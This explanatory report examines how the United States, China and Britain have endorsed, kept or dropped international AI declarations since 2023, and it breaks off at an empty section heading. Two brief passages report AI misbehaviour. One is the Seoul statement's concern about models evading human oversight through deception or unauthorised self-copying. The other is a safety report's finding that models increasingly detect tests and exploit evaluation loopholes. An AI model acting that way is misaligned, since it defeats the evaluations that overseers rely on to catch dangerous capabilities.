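# How leading AI states have treated international AI commitments since 2023

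## What have the leading AI states promised, and how binding is it?

Since 2023 governments have negotiated a series of international texts on artificial intelligence, some on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and others on military AI. The first was a joint "call to action" from a conference on military AI in The Hague in February 2023. That November, at a summit in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the safety of frontier models. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, along with two more on military AI. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has since produced a treaty, and US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping have reached several understandings, the latest at their meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026.

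These texts contain many promises, but most create no legal obligation for anyone, and none is a treaty in force for the United States, China or Britain. They are public statements of intent, useful mainly because outsiders can compare them with what a government later did.

### Why these three states

The United States and China are commonly described as the leading AI states. The UK government (2023) named both when it announced that it had convened the "leading AI nations" at Bletchley. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) describes the United States as the world's leading AI power, and *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes China as the United States' "main AI rival". In a stricter sense, a lead is the distance between one state's AI and its nearest rival's, measured in model performance,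 months of delay or computing power. These descriptions don't measure that distance or show whether it is growing.

These two are also worth watching for a practical reason, which is that a promise to test or restrain frontier models places the greatest burden on the countries whose companies build them. The Bletchley text places a "particularly strong responsibility" on the developers of frontier AI, and the ministers who met in Seoul six months later spoke of outside evaluations for risky models "developed in our jurisdictions". A government with no such developer at home can endorse such language while giving up almost nothing.

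Britain is a useful comparison because it has had to decide on the same texts as the United States from a weaker position. It hosted Bletchley and co-chaired Seoul, and its government told the UK Parliament that it had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced models (now the AI Security Institute). Britain therefore has expertise and a stake in the subject, but it is not competing with China for first place. If a growing lead makes a state less willing to make commitments, Britain should keep endorsing texts that Washington turns down. However, Britain is a close American ally and may simply follow Washington, so agreement between them is harder to interpret than disagreement.

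### The forms a commitment can take

The strongest form of commitment is a treaty in force, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which legally binds the states that have ratified it. When ministers at the Seoul summit discussed AI that might help someone build chemical weapons, they stressed the importance of acting consistently with the convention, which binds its parties regardless of what the ministers said.

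A treaty that a state has signed but not ratified has some legal effect on that state, though a limited one. Signature shows an intention to join, and ratification is the later step by which the state consents to be bound. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records that the United States and the United Kingdom signed on 5 September 2024 and that neither has ratified. It lists only the European Union as having ratified, in May 2026, and gives no date for entry into force.

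Most of the texts are political declarations, which governments endorse publicly without taking on a legal obligation. When the US State Department launched its own declaration on military AI, it described it as "non-legally binding guidelines", according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI*. Strictly speaking, states sign treaties and endorse declarations, but news reports say "signed" for both, which makes declarations sound more binding than they are.

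Governments can be reluctant to endorse even non-binding commitments. In February 2026, 85 countries attended the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 of them endorsed its non-binding outcome on the day, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026). Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Some of the 50 that did not endorse the text presumably thought it would constrain them despite having no legal force. Waldersee's other explanation is that strained relations between the United States and Europe made countries wary of joint agreements in general. The number of endorsements alone does not show how much each explanation accounts for.

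A vote for a resolution in the UN General Assembly is weaker still. The Assembly makes recommendations to its members, and a state that votes in favour approves the recommendation without committing itself to anything. Recorded votes are easy to check, however. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, notes that every nuclear-armed state, which includes all three states covered here, voted against or abstained on a 2025 resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. When the Assembly adopts a text by consensus, as it did with a 2024 resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, there is no tally, so governments that were keen can't be distinguished from those that merely went along.

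The least binding kind of commitment is an understanding that an official reports orally. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports that Xi urged both sides to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Bessent described a rule for armed forces, while Xi stated an aim for AI in general. The two are compatible, but an oral report provides no agreed wording that anyone could later hold either government to.

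This ranking covers only legal weight, and declarations with the same legal standing can differ greatly in how much they demand. The A Coruña declaration contained 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and the sharing of information about national oversight. The New Delhi declaration, from the same month, had no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah pointed out. The United States and China endorsed the New Delhi declaration but not the A Coruña one. This is consistent with a preference for undemanding promises, but the subject matter could also explain it, since the A Coruña text was about weapons and the New Delhi text was mostly about development and access.

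### The texts and the three states' positions

| Text | Date | Legal form | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Political declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul Declaration and Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | Political declarations | Endorsed both | Endorsed neither | Endorsed both |
| Paris summit declaration | February 2025 | Political declaration | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
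| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Political declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Signatures from September 2024 | Treaty; no entry into force recorded | Signed, not ratified | Not a signatory | Signed, not ratified |
| US-led declaration on military AI | February 2023; first large group of endorsers in November 2023 | Political declaration | Author and endorser | Absent | Endorsed |
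| REAIM call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | Political declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM blueprint for action, Seoul | 2024 | Political declaration | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| REAIM pathways to action, A Coruña | February 2026 | Political declaration | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| US-China undertakings of 2026 | September and November 2026 | Understandings that officials have reported | Party | Party | Not involved |

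The positions for the general summits come from the published lists of endorsers in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the Paris text on the Prime Minister of Canada's site (2025), and the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). When 45 countries joined the American military declaration in November 2023, Amber Wang of the South China Morning Post reported that Britain had endorsed it and China had not. The September entry in the last row is an agreement to set up a channel on AI safety, reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

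Sources disagree on whether China endorsed the 2023 REAIM text. Waldersee's report leaves China out of both the 2023 and 2024 texts. RSIS says China endorsed the 2023 one, as does a Reuters report from the time, *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* adds that every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia joined. Waldersee's later report probably confused the two summits.

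Endorser lists also keep growing after a summit ends. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year late. The A Coruña list had 35 names on the first day and 40 when RSIS wrote three weeks later, and the version in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45. Any claim that a state "did not endorse" therefore needs a date. The phrase also covers different situations. The United States saw the Paris text and declined to endorse it. China may be missing from a list because it also declined, or because the organisers never sought its endorsement. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that China sent representatives to Seoul and took part in the ministers' discussion, but its name is still missing from the ministers' statement.

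The United States and China both joined three of the nine multilateral texts, both stayed out of one, and split on the other five. Britain and the United States took the same position on every text except the A Coruña text of 2026, which Britain endorsed and the United States did not.

### Refusing, breaking, lapsing, replacing

The table records who joined each commitment but not who kept it, and news coverage often blurs the two. Forces News' headline *China opts out as 60 countries agree on the responsible military use* and Waldersee's 2026 headline both use "opt out", which suggests leaving an arrangement. Each state had only declined to endorse a new text, and China's endorsement of the 2023 call to action still stood.

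Four kinds of conduct need separating. The examples are invented.

- Refusing a promise means declining to make it: a state receives an invitation to pledge safety tests for every new frontier model and stays off the list.
- Breaking a promise means acting against it while it still applies: the state makes that pledge and then approves a model that nobody has tested.
- Letting a promise lapse means allowing it to run out through inaction: the state agrees to hold regular talks on test results, attends the first round and never schedules another.
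- Replacing a promise with a weaker text means moving to softer language on the same subject: the state that pledged tests endorses a new declaration that merely "encourages" them, and from then on cites only the new one.

Each kind calls for different evidence. A list of endorsers is enough to establish a refusal. Establishing a breach requires proof of what the state did and a commitment worded precisely enough for the act to contradict it. The evidence for a lapse is a lack of follow-up, so someone has to decide how long that must last before it counts, which is easier when the state has missed a deadline. Replacement is the hardest to spot because the state endorsed both the old commitment and the new one, so its record of endorsements looks perfect.

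Refusal is also the weakest of the four as evidence of bad faith. A government that rejects a text because it does not intend to follow it is more candid than one that endorses the text and ignores it. Refusals still matter, because a state can avoid breaches by refusing every demanding text.

### A test for the record

Three questions sort the cases. What did the text ask for? What did the state do? Would it have done so anyway?

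How much a commitment requires depends partly on its verb. At Seoul, ministers said that through their safety institutes they "plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate". Someone can check whether any sharing took place, though "as appropriate" lets any government justify not sharing. In the New Delhi declaration, the endorsers "take note of" a charter on access to AI resources. It is difficult to see how a state could fail to do that, and complying with a text that requires so little shows nothing about how seriously a state takes its commitments.

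The second question concerns compliance, meaning conduct that matches what a state promised, whatever the reason. Some of that conduct is public, such as setting up an institute, publishing test results or attending a meeting. With military AI, much of it is secret, and the request in the A Coruña text that states share information about oversight applies only "where consistent with national security".

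The third question is the hardest because of selection, meaning that states tend to accept only promises they would have carried out anyway. For example, the Bletchley Declaration committed its endorsers to an agenda that included "developing relevant public sector capability" on AI safety. Britain complied when it launched its AI Safety Institute. But Britain also hosted the summit, and it was setting up the institute at about the time it was gathering endorsements, so the declaration is very unlikely to have been the reason.

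One way to approach the third question is to look at states that did not endorse a text. The Seoul Declaration supported the creation of AI safety institutes, and China did not endorse it. CSIS reports that by the Paris summit China had nevertheless announced its own body in response to calls for a Chinese institute, though it works somewhat differently from the American and British ones. If a state that did not endorse the declaration moves in the same direction as those that did, the declaration explains less of what the endorsers did. The comparison is imperfect because China had endorsed similar language at Bletchley. A promise that a state kept even after it became burdensome would be stronger evidence.

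## What did the United States and China do about the Bletchley and Seoul declarations?

The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which makes it the fairest text for comparing them. Its endorsers agreed to identify the frontier AI risks that concerned them all and to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks. Each would also develop "risk-based policies" at home, tools for safety testing, and public bodies with the expertise to use them. They resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety, keep up a global dialogue and intensify their cooperation, and they looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

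The UK government's published text attaches conditions to much of this. Countries would collaborate "as appropriate", and their approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Some summaries make the text sound firmer than it is. For example, CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* describes the declaration as calling on developers to submit their models for safety testing. The declaration gives developers a responsibility for the safety of their models, "including through systems for safety testing", but does not require them to submit a model to anyone.

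The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced three texts, which the Australian Government has published together. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed the Seoul Declaration, which supports safety institutes and cooperation between them. They attached a Statement of Intent, which contains a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer Ministerial Statement. In it they:

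- recognised their "increasing role" in promoting credible external evaluations of frontier models developed in their countries, where those models could pose severe risks
- planned to share best practices and evaluation datasets through their institutes, as appropriate, and to work together on guidelines for safety testing
- resolved to work together on future evidence-based reports on AI risk
- planned to identify, with companies and researchers, the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit of February 2025.

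China endorsed none of the three Seoul texts. According to CSIS, the organisers invited it only to the ministers' meeting, so it was not present when the leaders agreed the other two. Asia Business Daily lists China among 19 countries at the ministers' session. Since 27 countries endorsed the Ministerial Statement, at least nine of them did so without attending, by that count. China attended but did not endorse it, which makes its absence from that statement look more deliberate than its absence from the other two texts.

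China's status had also been unclear at Bletchley. Britain did not list it among the "like-minded" participants in the second day's senior meeting, and it was missing from the official photograph. But The Japan Times (2023) reported that, according to China's science ministry, Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui had attended. China's compliance can therefore be judged only against the Bletchley text, while the United States and Britain can be judged against all four texts.

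### American policy and the safety institute

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI, on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. It required the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. The declaration called for this kind of risk-based policy, but it did not cause the order, which came first.

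Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked measures, including others on diversity programmes, student equity initiatives and offshore drilling. The reasons Trump gave at the top of the document concern diversity policy, the border, climate policy and inflation, and he gave none specific to AI.

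Removing this policy did not break the Bletchley commitment. The policy fitted the declaration, but the declaration left each country free to choose and change its own policies. A breach would require something closer to the United States having no policy at all on the risks of frontier models, and the government kept its testing body.

That body was the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had announced at the time of the Bletchley summit. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He complained that others had used regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

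The tasks the U.S. Department of Commerce set for CAISI are less of a break than his language suggests. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead evaluations of national-security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable" ones such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Seoul Ministerial Statement also gives biological and chemical weapons as examples of severe risk, but it includes another kind, models that evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. Commerce's examples leave this out, although the words "such as" would allow CAISI to study it.

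CAISI was also given tasks that had no counterpart in the Seoul texts. It would assess adversaries' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, track the state of international competition, and represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This doesn't contradict the Seoul texts, since a country can share testing methods with its partners while lobbying against their rules. But the same office now has both jobs, and they will sometimes conflict.

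CAISI's testing later grew. In the first week of May 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow the government to evaluate models before their public release and to continue testing afterward (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent agency, NIST. Developers often supply a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some of the testing can happen in classified settings.

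OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing 2024 agreements to fit Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The outlet also reports that every major American developer of frontier models now takes part, and that the center's core function has changed little since the Biden years.

This closely matches the Seoul clause on external evaluations of models developed at home, but the clause probably did not influence it. NIST cites Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan to explain the new terms, and describes their purpose as national security. An administration with those priorities would probably have wanted early access to these models even without the Seoul summit.

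The word "credible" also calls for caution. NIST gives the number of evaluations but does not name the models or describe the findings, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the tests were. The agreements are voluntary. Tom's Hardware notes that CAISI has no permanent legal standing and that draft bills to change this have not passed, so a future administration could reorganise or close it. The outlet also reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job of director after four days. The Washington Post had found that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. An evaluator's credibility depends partly on its distance from such disputes, though this episode doesn't show that politics has affected any test result.

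In May the administration was reportedly considering a mandatory review of models before release, but the framework the White House finalised on 3 August 2026 is voluntary. Sherri Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that officials had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The ministers at Seoul had recognised their role in establishing "frameworks for managing risks", and the United States can now say it has one. But other governments can't learn much from a framework they can't read, and the ministers had also listed transparency among the principles of AI safety.

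### The network of institutes

The international network that leaders in Seoul aimed to build was operating within six months. The US Departments of Commerce and State co-hosted its first meeting in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Ahead of the meeting, NIST announced a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI systems, findings from a first joint testing exercise, and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (AI-generated images, audio and text).

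The founding document, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), presents the network as building on the Seoul Statement of Intent. This is an unusually direct link between a promise and an action. Even so, the promise may not have caused the action, because the Biden administration had helped to draft the statement and was already committed to the idea.

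The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya had not endorsed the Statement of Intent. Germany and Italy had, but they have no separate seats because the Commission represents the EU.

China is not in the network of safety institutes. The Bletchley Declaration's endorsers had promised to support an "internationally inclusive" research network, and a network without one of the two leading AI states is hard to call inclusive. It is less clear who is responsible for China's absence. The Seoul leaders had written of a network among "key partners", which lets the members choose whom to admit, and China may never have asked to join. The Bletchley Declaration also mentions supporting existing and new forms of collaboration, so members could argue that this network was meant to be only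 one of several.

The network continued after the change of government in Washington, but after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The founders had described their aim as cooperation on AI safety, while the British announcement discusses measuring what advanced AI can do and describes public trust as a condition for wider adoption.

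The evidence suggests that the network's work did not shrink as its language weakened, so this is not a clear case of members replacing a commitment with a weaker one. The network met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, and finished its first guidance document, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The guidance is for outside evaluators and covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, choose benchmarks and make results from different evaluators comparable. It also covers "capability elicitation", which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, so that a test doesn't underestimate it.

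This is more or less what the ministers planned in May 2024, when they wrote of sharing best practices and collaborating on testing guidelines. The United States was still a member when the guidance appeared. It is harder to tell how much American officials contributed, but AISI says the guidance builds on an earlier NIST publication, so American work went into it at least indirectly. The accompanying papers came from the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France.

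### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments also commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in time for the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. A panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations comments on the drafts. Membership of the panel is a fairly good measure of which governments support the report.

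In July 2025, the United States and China were both represented on the panel for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. The report's panel list gives Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Commerce Department, as the American nominee and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as the Chinese one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) include China but not the United States among the countries represented on the panel for the second edition. Bengio has confirmed that American officials gave feedback on earlier versions but declined to put their country's name to the final one.

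It is uncertain why the United States did not back the report. US officials may have objected to the content, or they may have been unwilling to join another international document while the administration was leaving other bodies. Objecting to the content on policy grounds would be odd, since the report makes no policy recommendations and carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government. Backing it would have had very little downside for the United States.

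The American government withdrew its support for the 2026 edition of the report before publication, but this had little effect on the report. Researchers at American universities helped to write it, and its industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. However, the government had endorsed a statement at Seoul in which ministers "resolve to work together to advance future evidence-based reports on AI risk", and the 2026 edition was such a report.

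China had not endorsed that statement but stayed involved. Besides the Chinese panel member, two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, served as senior advisers. Endorsement at Seoul therefore did not predict which country would stay involved. China had, however, already agreed at Bletchley to help build and sustain a shared scientific understanding of AI risks, and its participation was consistent with that promise. Participation also required little of China, because panel members give technical feedback and take on no obligations for their governments.

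The United States still takes some part in international discussion of AI. Brookings reports that it participated "at the working level" in a 2026 UN meeting on AI, where White House adviser Katie Strickland emphasised adoption and economic growth. That is enough to satisfy the Bletchley promise to sustain a global dialogue, which did not specify how senior the participants should be or what they should discuss.

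### China's measures at home, and Britain's

Most of what China agreed to in the Bletchley declaration was domestic. China's version of a safety institute fits the clause on developing public-sector capability. The state-owned newspaper China Daily, covering the 2026 report, pointed to a second version of a national AI governance framework and to safety pledges by 17 Chinese companies. On its face, the framework fits the declaration's call for "respective risk-based policies".

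The existence of a framework, whether China's or the unpublished American one, is weak evidence about safety because it does not establish what developers have to do or whether anyone checks. China has revised its framework, while the United States revoked an executive order, kept the testing body and later finalised a separate voluntary scheme. China's record looks steadier, but the same leadership has been in power there throughout, which makes it easier to keep policy steady.

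Britain has followed through on most of what it endorsed, often by doing the administrative work. Its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, its nominee sits on the panel, and it coordinates the institutes' network. This required little restraint from Britain, which had proposed or hosted much of it.

The British institute has had difficulty getting access to models. At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The contrast with CAISI's 2026 agreements suggests that companies may find it harder to refuse their own government than a foreign one. But the two cases are two years apart, and models became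 much more capable in that time, which may also explain the difference.

### What companies promised at Seoul

On the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to a separate set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The others came from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Zhipu AI, a developer of large language models, was the only Chinese company on the original list.

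The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) reports that each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the risks of its frontier models. The framework would define thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate mitigation, would be "deemed intolerable", and describe how the company would stay below them. If mitigation could not keep the risk below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies were to define their thresholds before the Paris summit. More organisations joined later, and the list in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) last changed on 7 February 2025, days before that summit.

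The company commitments are much more precise than anything the governments promised each other, but governments did not make them. Zhipu's pledge committed Zhipu, not the Chinese state, and a breach by OpenAI or Meta would not be a breach by the United States. The leaders at Seoul merely "note" these commitments in their own declaration.

The promise to publish is the easiest to check. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. This shows that the practice spread, but dividing 12 by the 16 Seoul signatories would not give a compliance rate. The figure counts revised frameworks as well as new ones, leaves out companies that published in 2024 and changed nothing afterwards, and is not limited to companies that signed at Seoul. Measuring compliance would require checking whether each signatory had published a framework by February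 2025, and whether that framework contained thresholds precise enough for an outsider to tell when a model had crossed one.

Zhipu would be the most informative case because it operates under a government that endorsed none of the Seoul texts. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, said at the time that advanced AI brought "the crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety". The signing-day announcement shows that Zhipu made the pledge, but only a framework it published afterwards could provide evidence that it kept the pledge.

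The promise to hold back a dangerous model is harder to assess, because it applies only when a company concludes that a model has crossed its threshold. Some indirect evidence comes from Bengio and colleagues, who report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is consistent with the commitment to mitigate risks, but it doesn't test the commitment to stop, because the companies judged that the safeguards were enough.

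The same report also finds that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed before release. A company could therefore meet its commitment by publishing a framework and testing in good faith, yet still release a model it should have withheld, because the tests wrongly placed the model below the threshold. Government testers such as CAISI face the same difficulty.

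### Are the declarations too vague to break?

In most of the declarations' wording, the governments promised nothing definite, so their conduct can't count as breaking those parts. It is hard to imagine conduct that would contradict "we recognize our role", for example. The Bletchley clause on risk-based policies was loose enough to fit both Biden's executive order and its revocation.

A few clauses are different, because they describe something that a government either did or did not do.

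| What the endorsers undertook | Text | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop public-sector capability on AI safety | Bletchley | Met: institute founded, kept as CAISI | Apparently met: own body announced by early 2025 | Met |
| Build and sustain a shared scientific understanding of AI risks | Bletchley | Met until 2025; declined to back the 2026 report | Met: on the panel in 2025 and 2026 | Met |
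| Develop an international network of institutes | Seoul Statement of Intent | Met: hosted the launch, still a member in 2026 | Did not endorse; not a member | Met |
| Share best practices and work on testing guidelines | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Met as a member of the network | Did not endorse | Met |
| Promote external evaluations of risky models developed at home | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Met, with results mostly unpublished | Did not endorse | Partly met: access to models was incomplete in 2024 |
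| Work together on future reports on AI risk | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Not met for the 2026 report | Did not endorse; took part anyway | Met |

The clause on future reports is the best evidence against the objection, because it contains no "as appropriate" and its verb, "resolve", is about as strong as these texts get. The United States withheld its name from the 2026 report, while more than 30 countries and organisations gave theirs. That is hard to reconcile with a commitment to "work together to advance" the report, although a defender of the American position could fairly reply that officials commented on drafts and that the clause never obliged anyone to endorse the result. If the United States returns for the third edition, its absence from this one will look like a lapse, but if it stays away again, it will be reasonable to say that it abandoned the commitment.

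The plan on risk thresholds is unusual in having a date. Ministers hoped to develop proposals before the Paris summit in February 2025. A year after that date, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk were "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks". That suggests that governments had not agreed on common thresholds, although it doesn't rule out that some of them drafted proposals. The ministers planned to identify thresholds but had only an "ambition" to produce proposals by the date, so missing it would not be a breach. Responsibility would also fall on all 27 countries and the EU together, so in practice nobody could hold the United States or Britain individually responsible.

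The United States met four of the six undertakings in the table, and it fell short on the other two because of a single decision about one report. The four it met gave it something it wanted, such as early access to powerful models or a say in how other countries test them. Supporting the report offered it much less. This pattern is consistent with selection, but one dropped commitment is too few to establish it.

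The table shows no failures by China, but it lists only two Chinese commitments, and neither required China to give anything up. China never promised to promote outside testing of its companies' models, which would have demanded the most of it. Its clean record is therefore weaker evidence about its reliability than the mixed American record is about that of the United States.

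## Why did the United States and Britain refuse the Paris declaration, then sign the one in New Delhi?

The United States and Britain had endorsed every text from Bletchley and Seoul, so the Paris declaration of February 2025 was the first from a general AI summit that either country refused. The two countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, and China signed both declarations.

France hosted the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February, with India as co-host. The closing text was called the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. A Council of the EU document of the same title (2025) shows that EU delegations had the version for adoption by 7 February, before the summit began.

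According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the Paris statement's priorities included wider access to AI, technology that is "transparent", "safe" and "secure and trustworthy", and AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet". The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) also reports a call for better governance through a "global dialogue" and a warning against "market concentration". In the full text, which the Canadian prime minister's office published, participants reaffirmed a commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel at the United Nations. This was the statement's most definite promise, but UN members had already agreed to both in 2024.

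The Brussels Times reported on the final day that 58 countries had signed the Paris declaration, and CSIS later put the total at 61 countries and regional blocs. The French presidency had said more countries might join in the hours after the event, according to Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill of Reuters.

### Britain's reasons

The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration but objected that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". A government minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), repeated this almost word for word in a July letter to a member of the House of Lords. She also pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

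If we take Britain's explanation at face value, it refused because the text was too weak, and some of its other conduct fits this. It has replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its AI institute, and Twycross's letter describes plans for AI legislation that would fit "within a broader global approach to AI security".

Neither statement explained what clarity Britain had wanted or which security questions were missing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the text the government disagreed with. It is also unclear why Britain refused a text it considered mostly right but incomplete. It could have endorsed the text and kept arguing for additions, as governments often do with non-binding texts.

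Britain may instead have been following the United States, though Downing Street denied this, telling the BBC that the decision was "about our own national interest". On the same day, LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reported that Downing Street had complained that the declaration did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security". "Opportunity" was also the American theme in Paris, but the word is too common to be strong evidence of American influence.

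Britain had a motive to stay on good terms with the United States, because Trump had just decided to put tariffs on steel and aluminium. The BBC understood that Britain would not retaliate immediately. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. However, Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* calls the explanation based on tariffs and good relations "undeniably convenient" and looks for the cause in Britain's domestic AI policy instead. All of this evidence is circumstantial, and Britain's signing of the New Delhi declaration a year later is better evidence.

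### Washington's reasons

The United States gave no formal explanation for refusing the Paris declaration. Pineau and colleagues reported that it did not immediately give a reason, and the Law Gazette reported that it declined to give one. Two accounts of its objections relied on unnamed officials or other outlets. heise's *AI summit in Paris* cites a Politico report that the obstacle was wording about the sustainable and inclusive use of AI. CSIS writes that the United States "reportedly chafed" at the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity.

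The main evidence on the record is a speech US Vice President JD Vance gave on the last day of the Paris summit. In *Remarks*, Vance (2025) told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He never mentioned the declaration, so any link between his arguments and the refusal is an inference.

Most of Vance's speech was about regulation. He warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry", criticised the EU's rules on online content and data protection, and said that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He also suggested that large companies were asking for safety rules to protect their own position. The declaration regulated none of this, so his complaints applied much more to European law than to the declaration.

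A second theme was American dominance. Vance called the United States "the leader in AI" and said the administration planned to keep it that way, with the most powerful systems built in the country on chips designed and manufactured there. He added that this didn't mean the United States wanted to "go it alone", and invited other countries to work with it and follow its approach to regulation. He also accepted a need for "international regulatory regimes", provided that they encouraged the technology instead of strangling it.

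Vance also warned against partnering with authoritarian regimes, which he said "never pays off in the long-term". He did not name China, but his examples, cheap surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, clearly pointed to it. Even so, China's support for the Paris declaration was probably not why the United States refused to sign, because the United States later endorsed the New Delhi declaration alongside China, Russia and Iran.

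The reported objection to the wording is more plausible. Vance used part of his speech to attack what he saw as ideological bias in AI, and the statement had "inclusive" in its title. The administration was less than a month old, so it had had little time to influence a text that others had been negotiating. It may have found refusing easier than renegotiating the wording, though this too is a guess.

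### The text in New Delhi

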